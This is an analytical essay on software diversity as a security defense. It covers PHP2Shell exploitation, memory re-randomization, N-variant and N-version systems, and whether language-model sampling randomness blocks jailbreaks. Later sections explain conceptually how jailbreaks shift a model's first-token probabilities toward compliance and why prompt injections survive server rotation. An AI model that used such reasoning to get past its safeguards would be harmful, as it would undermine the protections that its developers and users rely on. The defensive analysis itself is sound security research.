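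Luitjes estimates that an attacker who tries the 50 most common combinations of PHP and operating system, each with about 1,000 possible numbers of workers, would make 50,000 attempts. At an optimistic ten seconds each, these would take almost six days, and background traffic would force the attacker to repeat many of them. The attempts would also use up the site's connections, so the owner would probably notice and block them.

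Fifty thousand possibilities amount to slightly less than sixteen bits, about the same as the library offset in the 2004 attack on Apache. This attack is much slower, making one guess every ten seconds, compared with about 150 a second in 2004. But the possibilities are far from equally likely, so an attacker would start with the common builds and default settings. Luitjes says that quiet websites with a nearly standard setup and no bot protection might be unlucky.

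This variety comes from distributions compiling their own packages and administrators adjusting their own servers, and nobody designed it as a defense. It supports Aucsmith's doubt in 2003 about how uniform networks are. It is also fragile, because an exploit that covered all 50 builds would leave only the 1,000 possible numbers of workers to try, which would take less than three hours. VulnCheck's exploit was a step toward this, though only for one branch of PHP and one type of processor.

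Luitjes says he doesn't write exploits for a living, but other observers saw much the same. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Dozens of experts told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*) that no attempt had succeeded and that most public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

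### Honeypots and firewalls

The first well-documented success came on 24 October. Adel Karimi, who leads threat detection at the AI company Perplexity, runs honeypots, which are decoy servers that let researchers watch attackers. Three of his honeypots with PHP 8.4.26 recorded attackers running 35 commands. Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) describes the same two steps as in VulnCheck's exploit, a large memory leak followed by an attack that used addresses derived from it. According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (2026), Karimi warned that his honeypots had a single worker, which favors the attacker. Much of Luitjes's estimate depends on uncertainty about workers, which this setup removes.

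The following day, the Israeli security company Dream observed a more serious attack on one large manufacturer's firewalls, which filter network traffic, and linked it to a suspected Chinese group. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how the attacker chose targets. A search found about 19,000 of the firewalls on the internet, and about 5,000 revealed their software version. The attacker kept only the 240 in four countries that ran suitable releases with PHP 8.0.30. The exploit, combined with a flaw in the Linux kernel, gave the attacker full control of 25 machines, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government.

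This attacker avoided the variety among web servers by choosing a product that varies very little. A manufacturer ships the same PHP build with the same settings to all its customers, so an exploit made for one firewall has a good chance of working on the next. The attacker still had to adapt the known technique to that product, and Dream says the exploit was not a copy of any public one. The infrastructure had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, installed, and the style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. Even so, the exploit succeeded on only about one target in ten, and Dream's figures don't show why it failed on the rest.

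The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed on 26 October that attackers were exploiting both flaws. The feared mass exploitation still seemed not to have happened a day later, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). In late November, Arghire (2026) described another PHP flaw that opened a similar route of attack in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

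Variety probably slowed the attacks, but so did other measures: administrators rushed to install the patches, many sites filtered out suspicious requests, and some Japanese banks went offline. Successful attackers also have reason to stay unnoticed, so the number of confirmed break-ins is a minimum.

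## Changing the layout while the system runs

The attacks on PHP first read addresses from the server, then used them. The second step works only if the addresses are still correct. ASLR and diversifying compilers draw their random values once, at build time or startup, and a server may then keep the same layout for months. A moving-target defense keeps drawing new values while the system is in use, so what an attacker has learned goes out of date.

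The most studied form is re-randomization, which moves a running program's code to new places in memory. Other forms replace whole servers with fresh copies on a schedule or keep changing the machines' network addresses.

### Guessing at a layout that changes

Suppose first that the attacker has no leaked information about the layout and can only guess among *N* = 2^*n* equally likely layouts. If the layout is fixed, each failed guess rules out one layout, and the attacker needs (*N* + 1)/2 guesses on average. Shacham and colleagues compared this with the best case for re-randomization, in which the system draws a new layout after every guess, since drawing more often gains nothing.

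Now a failure rules nothing out, and every guess succeeds with probability 1/*N*. Let *E* be the expected number of guesses. The attacker always makes the first one. With probability 1 − 1/*N* it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with *E* guesses still to go:

*E* = 1 + (1 − 1/*N*) × *E*

Subtracting the right-hand *E* terms leaves *E*/*N* = 1, so *E* = *N* = 2^*n*. Constant re-randomization raises the expected number of guesses from (2^*n* + 1)/2 to 2^*n*, which is slightly less than double and equivalent to adding at most one bit of entropy. It would have stretched the 216-second attack on Apache to about seven minutes.

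An attacker who tries all *N* = 2^*n* possible guesses against a fixed layout is certain to succeed, which the averages don't show. If the layout changes after every guess, the chance that all *N* guesses fail is (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, which is close to 1/*e*, or 37 percent. Roughly one attacker in twenty will still be guessing after 3*N* tries.

### How soon a leak has to expire

Doubling the number of guesses an attacker needs is a small benefit for continually moving a program's code. A better reason to do it, which Shacham and colleagues noted in passing, is that re-randomization limits the damage when the layout leaks. This works only if the layout changes after the leak and before the attacker uses the leaked information.

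Take a server that changes its layout on a timer, and an attacker whose messages need 20 milliseconds to travel each way. The server sends out an address, the attacker's script spends one millisecond putting it into an exploit, and the exploit arrives 41 milliseconds after the leak. If the attacker can't tell when the next change is due, the chance that the address is still good is

1 − *t*/*T*

where *t* is the time between leak and use and *T* is the time between changes. (If *t* is longer than *T*, the chance is zero.) With a change every second, the attack succeeds 96 percent of the time. With one every 50 milliseconds it succeeds 18 percent of the time, so an attacker who can retry will need five or six attempts. A change every 20 milliseconds stops it completely. But an attacker in the same data center, who needs only two milliseconds in all, would still beat that timer nine times in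 ten.

### Which attacks depend on the target staying still

Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) argue in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* that changing the randomization often helps much less than one would expect. They divide attacks on randomized programs into five classes.

| Class of attack | How it gets past the randomization | What changing the randomization adds |
|---|---|---|
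| Circumvention | It doesn't depend on the randomized property, as with SQL injection against a random memory layout | Nothing |
| Deputy | It gets the program's own code to apply the secret transformation to the attacker's data | Nothing |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | It guesses, or makes many guesses equally good, for instance by filling memory with copies of the attack code | At most twice the work |
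| Probing | It obtains the secret with a leak and then uses it | Protection only if changes are very frequent |
| Incremental | It learns the secret piece by piece | Possibly a great deal |

The incremental class includes the byte-by-byte attack on a forking server. Evans and colleagues model a four-byte secret that the attacker works out one byte at a time, with the defender changing it after every *m* probes. Each byte takes between 1 and 256 probes, all equally likely, so there are 256^4 equally likely combinations. The attacker wins if the four searches together take no more than *m* probes. For *m* up to 256, their formula for this reduces to

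*m*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)(*m* − 3) / (24 × 256^4)

The table applies it to the four rates they considered, with the attacker making 300 probes a second.

| Secret changes after | Chance of learning it before the change | Average probes needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Certain | 514 | Under 2 seconds |
| 100 probes | 1 in 1,095 | 110,000 | 6 minutes |
| 50 probes | 1 in 18,650 | 930,000 | 52 minutes |
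| 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 8.5 million | 8 hours |
| 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 17 billion | 1.8 years |

Evans and colleagues call the defense ineffective at 50 or 100 probes, because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90 percent. That seems a little harsh, since even the slowest rate makes the attack take about 200 times longer. Still, having to spend six minutes wouldn't stop an attacker.

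The server can't count an attacker's probes, so it needs another trigger for changing the secret. A crash is an obvious one, and changing the secret after each crash comes close to the bottom row of the table. Evans and colleagues warn that an attacker may find a probe that doesn't set off the trigger, and they recommend using a timer as well as events such as crashes.

They were less hopeful about ordinary leaks. A script can build the exploit, so the defender has only about two network round trips to change the layout. They thought changing it that often would add too much overhead for most services.

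### Moving the code between output and input

Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues (2015) proposed a solution to the timing problem in *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures*. An earlier system for the research operating system MINIX 3 could change its layout once a second. They considered this far too slow because a remote attacker can leak an address and use it in much less than a second. A faster timer also wastes computation when nobody is communicating with the program.

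TASR moves a program's code before any input that follows an output, rather than on a timer. A remote attacker can learn something only when the program produces output, and can act on it only when the program next accepts input. When the program writes something, the operating system sets a flag. When the program next asks for input, the system checks the flag, moves the code, and clears the flag. A leaked code address is therefore out of date by the time the program reads the exploit, however fast the attacker's connection is.

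Moving the code is quick, because the system changes only the tables that map addresses to physical memory. Finding every pointer to the code is harder. If TASR misses one, the program will eventually jump to an empty address and crash. If it mistakes an ordinary number for a pointer and changes it, it damages the program's data. To avoid both errors, Bigelow and colleagues modified the gcc compiler to record where each code pointer is at every instruction.

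The test of TASR used a version of nginx with a real overflow and the attack tool from *Hacking Blind*. The tool pieced together a return address over several requests, as usual, but the code had moved by then and the address was no longer valid. The next of the attack's six stages, which searches for gadgets starting from that address, never finished.

TASR slowed a standard set of C programs by 2.1 percent on average and 10.1 percent at worst. As Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark mainly measured the extra bookkeeping rather than the slowdown from re-randomizing, because the programs do long calculations and hardly communicate. The slowest one re-randomized only twice, and another slowed by 5.5 percent without re-randomizing at all. By contrast, a web server would have to move its code at nearly every request.

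TASR needs a compiler setting that optimizes programs less than usual. The comparison also leaves out the slowdown from this setting, because Bigelow and colleagues compiled the unprotected programs with it too. *Adelie* (Nikolaev, Stone and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers of a competing system put this additional slowdown at 30 to 40 percent.

TASR also leaves the program's data in place, because C programmers often store data pointers as plain integers and no compiler can reliably tell which numbers to update. An attacker who learns where a function pointer is stored can still make the program use it without knowing the address it holds, much as attackers reused Readactor's trampolines. In *Dynamic and Secure Memory Transformation in Userspace*, Lyerly, Wang and Ravindran cite research showing that the stack can remain exploitable while the code keeps moving.

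TASR also doesn't cover browsers, where an attacker's JavaScript runs inside the program and can read memory without waiting for any output. It could not readily have been used against PHP2Shell either, because PHP is an interpreter with its own memory allocator. TASR doesn't support interpreters, and someone has to describe each custom allocator to it by hand.

### Shuffling every few milliseconds

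*Shuffler* (Williams-King, Gobieski and colleagues, 2016), the competing system, goes back to a timer and rearranges a program's functions every 20 to 50 milliseconds. It replaces each function pointer with an index into a hidden table, so after a shuffle it only has to update the table and doesn't have to search for pointers. Return addresses stay on the stack in encrypted form, and Shuffler re-encrypts them with each shuffle.

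Preparing a new arrangement takes about 15 milliseconds, which would use up most of a 20-millisecond period, so a separate thread does it in the background while the program keeps running on the old one. The program pauses for only 0.06 milliseconds. Even so, Shuffler slowed a standard set of benchmarks by 14.9 percent when it shuffled every 50 milliseconds. That is too much for wide adoption, by the estimate that Larsen and colleagues cite. Shuffler doesn't need a program's source code, but the linker must keep some information that finished programs usually lack. It also breaks some features, including C++ exceptions.

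The data-center attacker in the timing example could beat a 20-millisecond timer with one leaked address, but one address isn't enough against Shuffler because Shuffler moves each function separately. The attacker has to read many pages and collect gadgets, as Snow and colleagues did in their attack on Internet Explorer. Williams-King and colleagues report that published attacks of this kind take between 2.3 and 378 seconds.

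Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, measured this time directly. They assumed the attacker had a leaked pointer and recorded how long it took to collect a usable set of gadgets from programs such as nginx and Firefox. The longest safe interval between changes ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the program. Shuffler's 50-millisecond interval is at least thirty times shorter, so a defender who trusted these figures could shuffle less often and reduce the overhead. But the figures apply to one method of attack with the tools of 2020, and Ahmed and colleagues say that they don't carry over to other threats, such as timing leaks.

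Adelie applies the same idea to Linux drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate hardware such as network cards and disks. Nikolaev and colleagues chose drivers because they are less thoroughly tested than the core of the kernel, and because re-randomizing the whole kernel would have taken enormous effort. Adelie moves each driver to a new address every 1 to 20 milliseconds. Calls already in progress can finish at the old address, which Adelie removes after the last one ends.

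Web and database servers running on Adelie handled as many requests as before and used about 2 percent more processor time. In a test designed as a worst case, a program made calls to a dummy driver in a tight loop. The extra code around each call added about 4 percent overhead, and changing the stacks added another 6 percent.

Nikolaev and colleagues argue that attackers can't keep up with Adelie's moves, since all known attacks take several seconds. Those attacks collect gadgets page by page, but Adelie moves each driver as a block, so an attacker with one leaked pointer can locate the rest of that driver until the next move. A kernel attacker also often already runs programs on the machine and so has no network delay. Against such an attacker, Adelie's encryption of return addresses probably matters more than moving drivers on a timer.

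### Fresh servers and new network addresses

A cloud operator can apply moving-target defense to whole machines by regularly deleting servers and starting clean replacements. An intruder who has taken over a server loses it at the next replacement. But according to *Don't Wait to be Breached!* (2019), attackers can repeat an automated attack on the new machine, so the application has to change as well. In Evans and colleagues' terms, every attack is a circumvention attack if the replacement server is identical to the old one.

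If a company keeps changing its network addresses, a map that an attacker made on Monday is out of date by Tuesday. Legitimate users still have to find the machines, so the defender must tell them the new addresses without telling the attacker. In *Characterizing Network-Based Moving Target Defenses*, Green, MacFarland and colleagues define seven properties that determine whether such systems work and evaluate four systems against them.

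Movement can also make a system less secure. In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell built two mathematical models of a moving-target defense and found that some settings had this effect in both. A server that rotates among five operating systems, one of which has a flaw, will eventually run the flawed one. An attacker who needs only a brief success can keep trying until then, but would never have that chance against a server that stayed on one of the other four.

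Network defenses are still hard to compare fairly because studies measure different things. *MTD-Playground* (2026) lists the measurements in 15 representative studies. Some report how often attacks succeed, others how long they take, and the studies differ in which kinds of overhead for normal users they count. The paper proposes a framework for testing defenses under three common attack scenarios, measuring security and overhead together.

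### Rotating the machines under an AI model

*ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a moving-target defense for AI workloads. It relies on Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs applications on groups of machines in units called pods. Kubernetes can delete and recreate pods at any time, and ADA keeps replacing them automatically.

One of ADA's developers works at R6 Security, which sells a similar product. R6 Security's *AI Inference Is Static. Attackers Know It* makes the commercial case that companies set up the servers that run their models and leave them up indefinitely, which gives attackers hours or days to scan, probe and break in. The company says it rotates the environment the models run in, not the models themselves.

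Rotation can remove an intruder from a server and make a leaked memory address useless, but it doesn't stop jailbreaks or prompt injections. The new pod loads the same weights as the old one, and these attacks need the server only to pass text to the model. A jailbreak that worked before the rotation will work as well afterwards, and an AI agent that followed instructions hidden in a web page can follow them again from its new pod.

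*Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (2026) identifies the same gap in other work on Kubernetes security. The defenses it reviews protect the machines and the network but not the models running on them.

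## Running different versions together and comparing them

Re-randomization gives an attacker who learns a secret less time to use it, but a fast enough attacker still gets in. In *N-Variant Systems* (2006), Cox, Evans and colleagues proposed a defense that needs no secret. The server runs two or more variants of a program side by side, passes every input to all of them, and stops if they behave differently. The attacker may know exactly how each variant works, but has to attack all of them with the same input.

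### An address that works in only one variant

Suppose a server runs variants A and B of the same program. Every address in A starts with the bit 0, and every address in B starts with a 1. Many exploits write an address into the program's memory and make the program use it, as the lpr script did with a return address. If the attacker's address starts with a 0, it may send A where the attacker wants, but B has nothing at that address and crashes. If it starts with a 1, A crashes instead. A component called the monitor detects the crash and stops both variants before either can send a reply.

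In ASLR, one random bit would add almost no protection, because an attacker would guess it correctly half the time. When two variants run together, the attacker already knows the bit, but neither value works for both. The variants only need to have no valid address in common.

This setup also interferes with information leaks. If a flaw makes the program send out one of its addresses, A and B produce different replies, and a monitor that compares the contents will block them. An exploit that begins by reading addresses from the server, as VulnCheck's did with PHP, should fail at that step. A timing leak could still reveal the addresses, but knowing them doesn't help the attacker.

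Cox and colleagues also built variants that stop injected code. They put a one-byte tag in front of every instruction, `10101010` in one variant and `01010101` in the other. A software layer checks and removes each tag just before the instruction runs. Injected code reaches both variants with the same tags, so at least one variant rejects it.

### What the variants have to guarantee

Cox and colleagues require two properties. The first, normal equivalence, means that the variants stay in step on ordinary input. Their memory contents are never literally equal, because they store different addresses, so each variant *v* has a translation *C*~v~ that turns its state into the corresponding state of the original program. For B, the translation changes the first bit of every address. If *S*(*t*) is the original program's state after step *t*, and *S*~v~(*t*) is the variant's, then

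*C*~v~(*S*~v~(*t*)) = *S*(*t*) for every variant *v* and every step *t*

A proof would show that the variants start in equivalent states and that every normal step keeps them equivalent. A program that based a decision on the numerical value of an address would break this equivalence, though well-written programs rarely do this.

The second property, detection, requires that any input that would compromise one variant also put at least one other into an alarm state, such as a crash. This is slightly stronger than requiring that no single input compromise all the variants, because an unharmed variant helps only if the monitor can detect the attack.

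Detection depends on normal equivalence. If an attacker first uses a race condition to put A and B into different states, the next input might reach a flawed function in A while B handles it harmlessly in other code. The attacker would then compromise A without triggering an alarm in B.

For a program the size of a web server, nobody can realistically prove normal equivalence or compare the variants after every instruction. Cox and colleagues instead compared them at each system call (a request to the operating system) and relied on informal arguments for the steps in between.

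### Attacks that get past the comparison

Disjoint addresses don't stop an attack that relies only on distances between items in memory. If a buffer lies next to a variable that holds the user's access rights, input that overflows the buffer can change that variable without containing any address. The distance is the same in A and B, so both variants grant the attacker access and the monitor finds no difference.

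An attacker may also be able to change only part of an address. PCs store the lowest byte of an address first, so a short overflow can replace the low bytes and leave the first bit unchanged. The altered address is then valid in both variants and leads to the same place in each. Cox and colleagues consider this unlikely in most situations.

The instruction tags, like instruction-set randomization, don't stop return-to-libc attacks. Disjoint addresses would stop the usual form of that attack if the libraries also sit at different addresses. Neither variation affects SQL injection.

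### Twice the computing

In their first prototype, Cox and colleagues ran the variants on separate machines. The average response time rose from 0.2 to 2.9 milliseconds, and harmless differences, such as the time shown on a web page, could set off false alarms. They then modified the Linux kernel to run both variants on one machine. When both try to read from the network, for example, the kernel reads once and gives them the same data. It blocks a few operations that could break this setup, including starting another program, which the Apache server they tested did not need to do.

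| Setup | Light load: data per second | Light load: response time | Heavy load: data per second | Heavy load: response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Apache | 2.36 MB | 2.35 ms | 9.70 MB | 17.65 ms |
| Two variants, disjoint addresses | 2.04 MB | 2.77 ms | 5.06 MB | 34.20 ms |
| Two variants, tagged instructions | 1.80 MB | 3.02 ms | 3.55 MB | 48.30 ms |

Under light load, running two variants with disjoint addresses made responses only about 18 percent slower, because the server spent most of its time waiting for input and output, which the kernel handled once for both variants. Under heavy load the processor became the bottleneck, and doing every calculation twice cut the server's capacity by 48 percent, far beyond the limit that Larsen and colleagues cite for wide adoption. These measurements come from a Pentium 4. A processor with several cores can run the variants at the same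 time, but the second variant still occupies a core that could be serving other users.

Comparing the variants also means that a detected attack interrupts the program instead of breaking into it, because the monitor has to restart the variants after an alarm. Cox and colleagues count this as success. But an attacker can set off the alarm again, and Shacham and colleagues' objection to automatic shutdowns applies here too.

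### Two safe methods that are unsafe together

Applying several kinds of randomization to the same two variants, in the hope of stopping more attacks, can weaken the protection each kind gives by itself. Cox and colleagues warned of this, and Davis, Larsen and colleagues (2016) confirmed it in *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* with several combinations that are open to attack even though each method in them is safe alone. The research company Galois, where some of the work took place, explains one of these combinations in *Automated Software Diversity*.

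Suppose the defender shuffles the functions, so that the one an attacker wants to run is at address 5000 in A and 7000 in B. In both variants the return address lies 100 bytes from the start of a vulnerable buffer. The attacker can write only one value there, and either choice will send one of the variants to the wrong address.

Now the defender also shuffles the variables on the stack. This moves the buffer, so the return address is still 100 bytes away in A but only 84 bytes away in B. The extra randomness lets the attacker give each variant a different address in the same overflow, with 7000 at distance 84 and 5000 at distance 100. A uses 5000 and B uses 7000, so both run the function and the monitor detects nothing wrong.

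The same thing can happen with a respected defense that uses no randomness. SafeStack, an option in the clang compiler, moves vulnerable buffers to a separate stack, away from the return addresses. An overflow can then reach the calling function's data without first overwriting a return address and thereby exposing the attack.

For such systems, Galois recommends two "twin" variants that arrange their data identically but differ in their code positions and in the keys that scramble their data. A third variant can store its variables in reverse order, so that an overflow in one direction overwrites something else. Cox and colleagues had proposed a similar rule that, for every kind of attack, the system should include two variants that differ only in the property meant to stop it. By their count, *n* two-way variations need *n* + 1 variants, so every added protection requires another running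 copy.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Variants made from one program share its logic, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake in that logic. Programs written separately might not share the mistake. N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, is based on this idea. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority result becomes the output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together on only one input in a million.

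In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

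The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent of the total. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight versions failed on two of those.

To find out what independence would predict, let *p*~i~ be the share of inputs on which version *i* fails. The probability that none of the versions fails on a given input is

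*P*~0~ = (1 − *p*~1~)(1 − *p*~2~) … (1 − *p*~27~)

If *P*~1~ is the probability that exactly one version fails, then two or more fail with probability 1 − *P*~0~ − *P*~1~. The measured failure rates give a prediction of about 126 such inputs in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual number was ten times as high, roughly 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions fail independently.

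The shared faults found in the first analysis all involved versions from both universities, so which university the programmers came from doesn't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers tested for only one of the two.

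Versions can fail together more often than independence predicts even if their programmers never influence one another. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version independently fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the inputs, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

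Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done. The 1986 paper covers one small program and concludes only that N-version systems may be less reliable than theory predicts.

### Correlated versions can still beat one

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) point out in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* that shared failures were still fairly rare in the 1986 data, so several versions could be more reliable than one. Knight and Leveson's published counts are detailed enough to calculate the improvement by finding, for each input, the share of all 2,925 possible groups of three versions in which at least two fail.

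| | Average failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version | 702 |
| Majority vote of three | 37 |
| Majority vote of three, if failures were independent | 1 |

If the versions had failed independently, the combined system would have been more than thirty times as reliable as it was. Even so, it failed only about a nineteenth as often as a single version.

This is a strong argument for using voting to protect against accidents, but a weaker one for using it against attackers. The 37 failures are an average over random inputs, but an attacker searches for the inputs that cause failures and sends only those. Cowan had warned of this difference in 2003. However, a system that stops at any difference is harder to fool than one that takes a majority vote, because the versions would have to fail at the same time and in the same way.

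Cost was the other obstacle. *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?* (Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues, 2006) cites estimates that each additional version costs about 70 to 80 percent as much as the first. The saving comes from shared work, such as analyzing the requirements.

### Flaws that operating systems share

A defender who can't afford to write a program several times can use different existing products instead. Garcia and colleagues considered systems that run the same service on at least four servers and keep working correctly if an attacker takes over one. This design only helps if the attacker needs a separate flaw for each server. Running a different operating system on each one might ensure that.

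Garcia and colleagues examined 2,270 vulnerabilities reported to a US government database between 1994 and 2011 to see how often eleven operating systems had flaws in common. They counted the flaws shared by each pair of systems, first for full installations and then for servers that had no extra applications and that an attacker could reach only over the network.

| Pair | Shared flaws, full installation | Shared flaws, minimal server attacked over the network |
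|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 265 | 85 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 10 | 3 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 2 | 1 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 0 | 0 |

Shared ancestry explains most of the pattern. Windows 2003 had 560 known flaws, almost half of which were also in Windows 2000. Systems from different families shared few flaws or none. On minimal servers, 18 of the 55 pairs of systems had no flaw in common over the whole period.

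Only seven flaws affected four or more of the operating systems on minimal servers. The most widespread, which affected six, was in the code that handles internet connections and let an attacker disrupt a machine but not take it over. Another affected five systems through BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses. Using different operating systems doesn't help much if they all run the same application.

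The counts could be too high or too low. Garcia and colleagues assume that one exploit works on every system with a given flaw, but an attacker may have to write a separate one for each. The database may also leave out affected systems. Its entry for a flaw in the remote-login program telnet listed four systems but linked to notices from Debian and Red Hat, which may have had the same flaw. The data are also old, and several of the systems are no longer in use.

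### Versions written by language models

Language models can take over much of the work of writing another version. Galapagos, a system from 2024, has a model rewrite an existing program and then checks that each variant is equivalent to the original. Such variants can protect against compiler bugs, because a compiler may translate one variant wrongly and another correctly. They can't protect against mistakes in the original program's logic, since every equivalent variant reproduces them.

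In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They had 23 models, running in five coding tools, each write the interceptor program from its specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Using a different programming language often made no difference to which inputs caused failures. Of the 146 pairs of versions that had failures and were written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

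Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, for example, the circle through them is very large, but a circle just wide enough to reach the outer two will contain all three. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures over how to compare angles, but the circle mistake looks more like a weakness in the models' ability to do geometry.

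A majority vote of three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad version that failed 10,469 times. Without that version, the average was about 173 failures. The same adjustment to the 1986 data gives an average of 358 failures for a human-written version, still almost ten times the 37 for a vote of three. Voting helped the agents' programs less because so many of them had the same fault. A group of three usually either never failed or failed on about 419 inputs. The eleven accepted versions written with OpenAI's Codex had no failures, so voting could not have improved on them.

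One specification is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but a larger study points the same way. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they measured how much of the possible gain from voting was real:

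(reliability of the vote − average reliability of one version) / (reliability of the vote if failures were independent − average reliability of one version)

A score of 1 would mean that voting helped as much as it would if the versions failed independently, and 0 that it didn't help. Three versions from the same model scored 0.27, and five did no better, at 0.24. Mixing models raised the score to 0.44. Changing the prompt hardly mattered, even though one of the three prompts asked for unconventional solutions. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.91 for five. The best pairing of models reached 0.97, slightly below the best model alone, at 0.98.

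The twelve models were mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may share fewer mistakes. In this study, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, but versions from the same strong model still tended to fail together. Failures were also more correlated on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, which attackers are especially likely to try.

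Both experiments counted wrong answers. Neither looked for security flaws or tried one exploit on several versions, so they give only indirect evidence about exploit reuse. The most relevant evidence comes from about 650 faulty programs that Nogueira and colleagues inspected by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. An attacker who understood that mistake could look for an input that triggers it in most of the programs at once.

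## Random sampling in copies of one language model

Compilers and operating systems have to add randomness to programs, but language models already have some because they draw each next word at random, which is called sampling. An attack that works in one session may therefore fail in the next.

### How temperature changes the draw

After each draw, the software adds the chosen word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the word after it. (The words are really tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.)

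A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely words. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they are. At any other temperature *T* above zero, it raises each probability *p*~i~ to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*p*~i~^(1/*T*) / (*p*~1~^(1/*T*) + *p*~2~^(1/*T*) + …)

At temperature 0 it always takes the likeliest word. Suppose a user asks for something that the developers trained the model to refuse, and the reply can begin with only three words:

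| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 70% | 22% | 7% |

The first word strongly affects the rest of the reply because the model continues from the text already there. A reply that begins with "Sure" is much more likely to comply.

### What differs between two sessions

Two sessions with the same weights and the same input start with the same probabilities for the next word. Only random sampling can make their outputs differ, and once it has produced different words, each session continues from its own text.

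The probabilities are not quite identical in practice, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers can change the rounded sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The last digits of a probability therefore depend on how busy the server is, and even at temperature 0 a chatbot may answer the same question in different ways.

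Such tiny errors change the chosen word only when the two top candidates are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, so they won't stop an attack that has made "Sure" nine times as likely as everything else. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt through the small model Qwen3-8B at temperature 0, first alone and then in four different batches. Three of the four batched outputs matched the original exactly, and the other matched it up to the 58th token. A test of one prompt can't show how often outputs differ.

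### An exploit that doesn't need the secret

Sampling does well on most of the five conditions for useful diversity. The attacker can't predict the random draws, each session makes its own draws, and a reply of a few hundred words has an enormous number of possible wordings. The model also stays just as useful at ordinary temperatures.

Random sampling fails the condition that the attack must depend on the property that varies. An exploit for a memory flaw contains an address that must be right for the target, but nothing in a jailbreak or prompt injection has to match the random draw. The attack changes the text from which the model computes its probabilities. If it changes the probabilities of the three words in the example to 5, 90 and 5 percent, nine draws in ten will produce "Sure", whatever random numbers the software uses.

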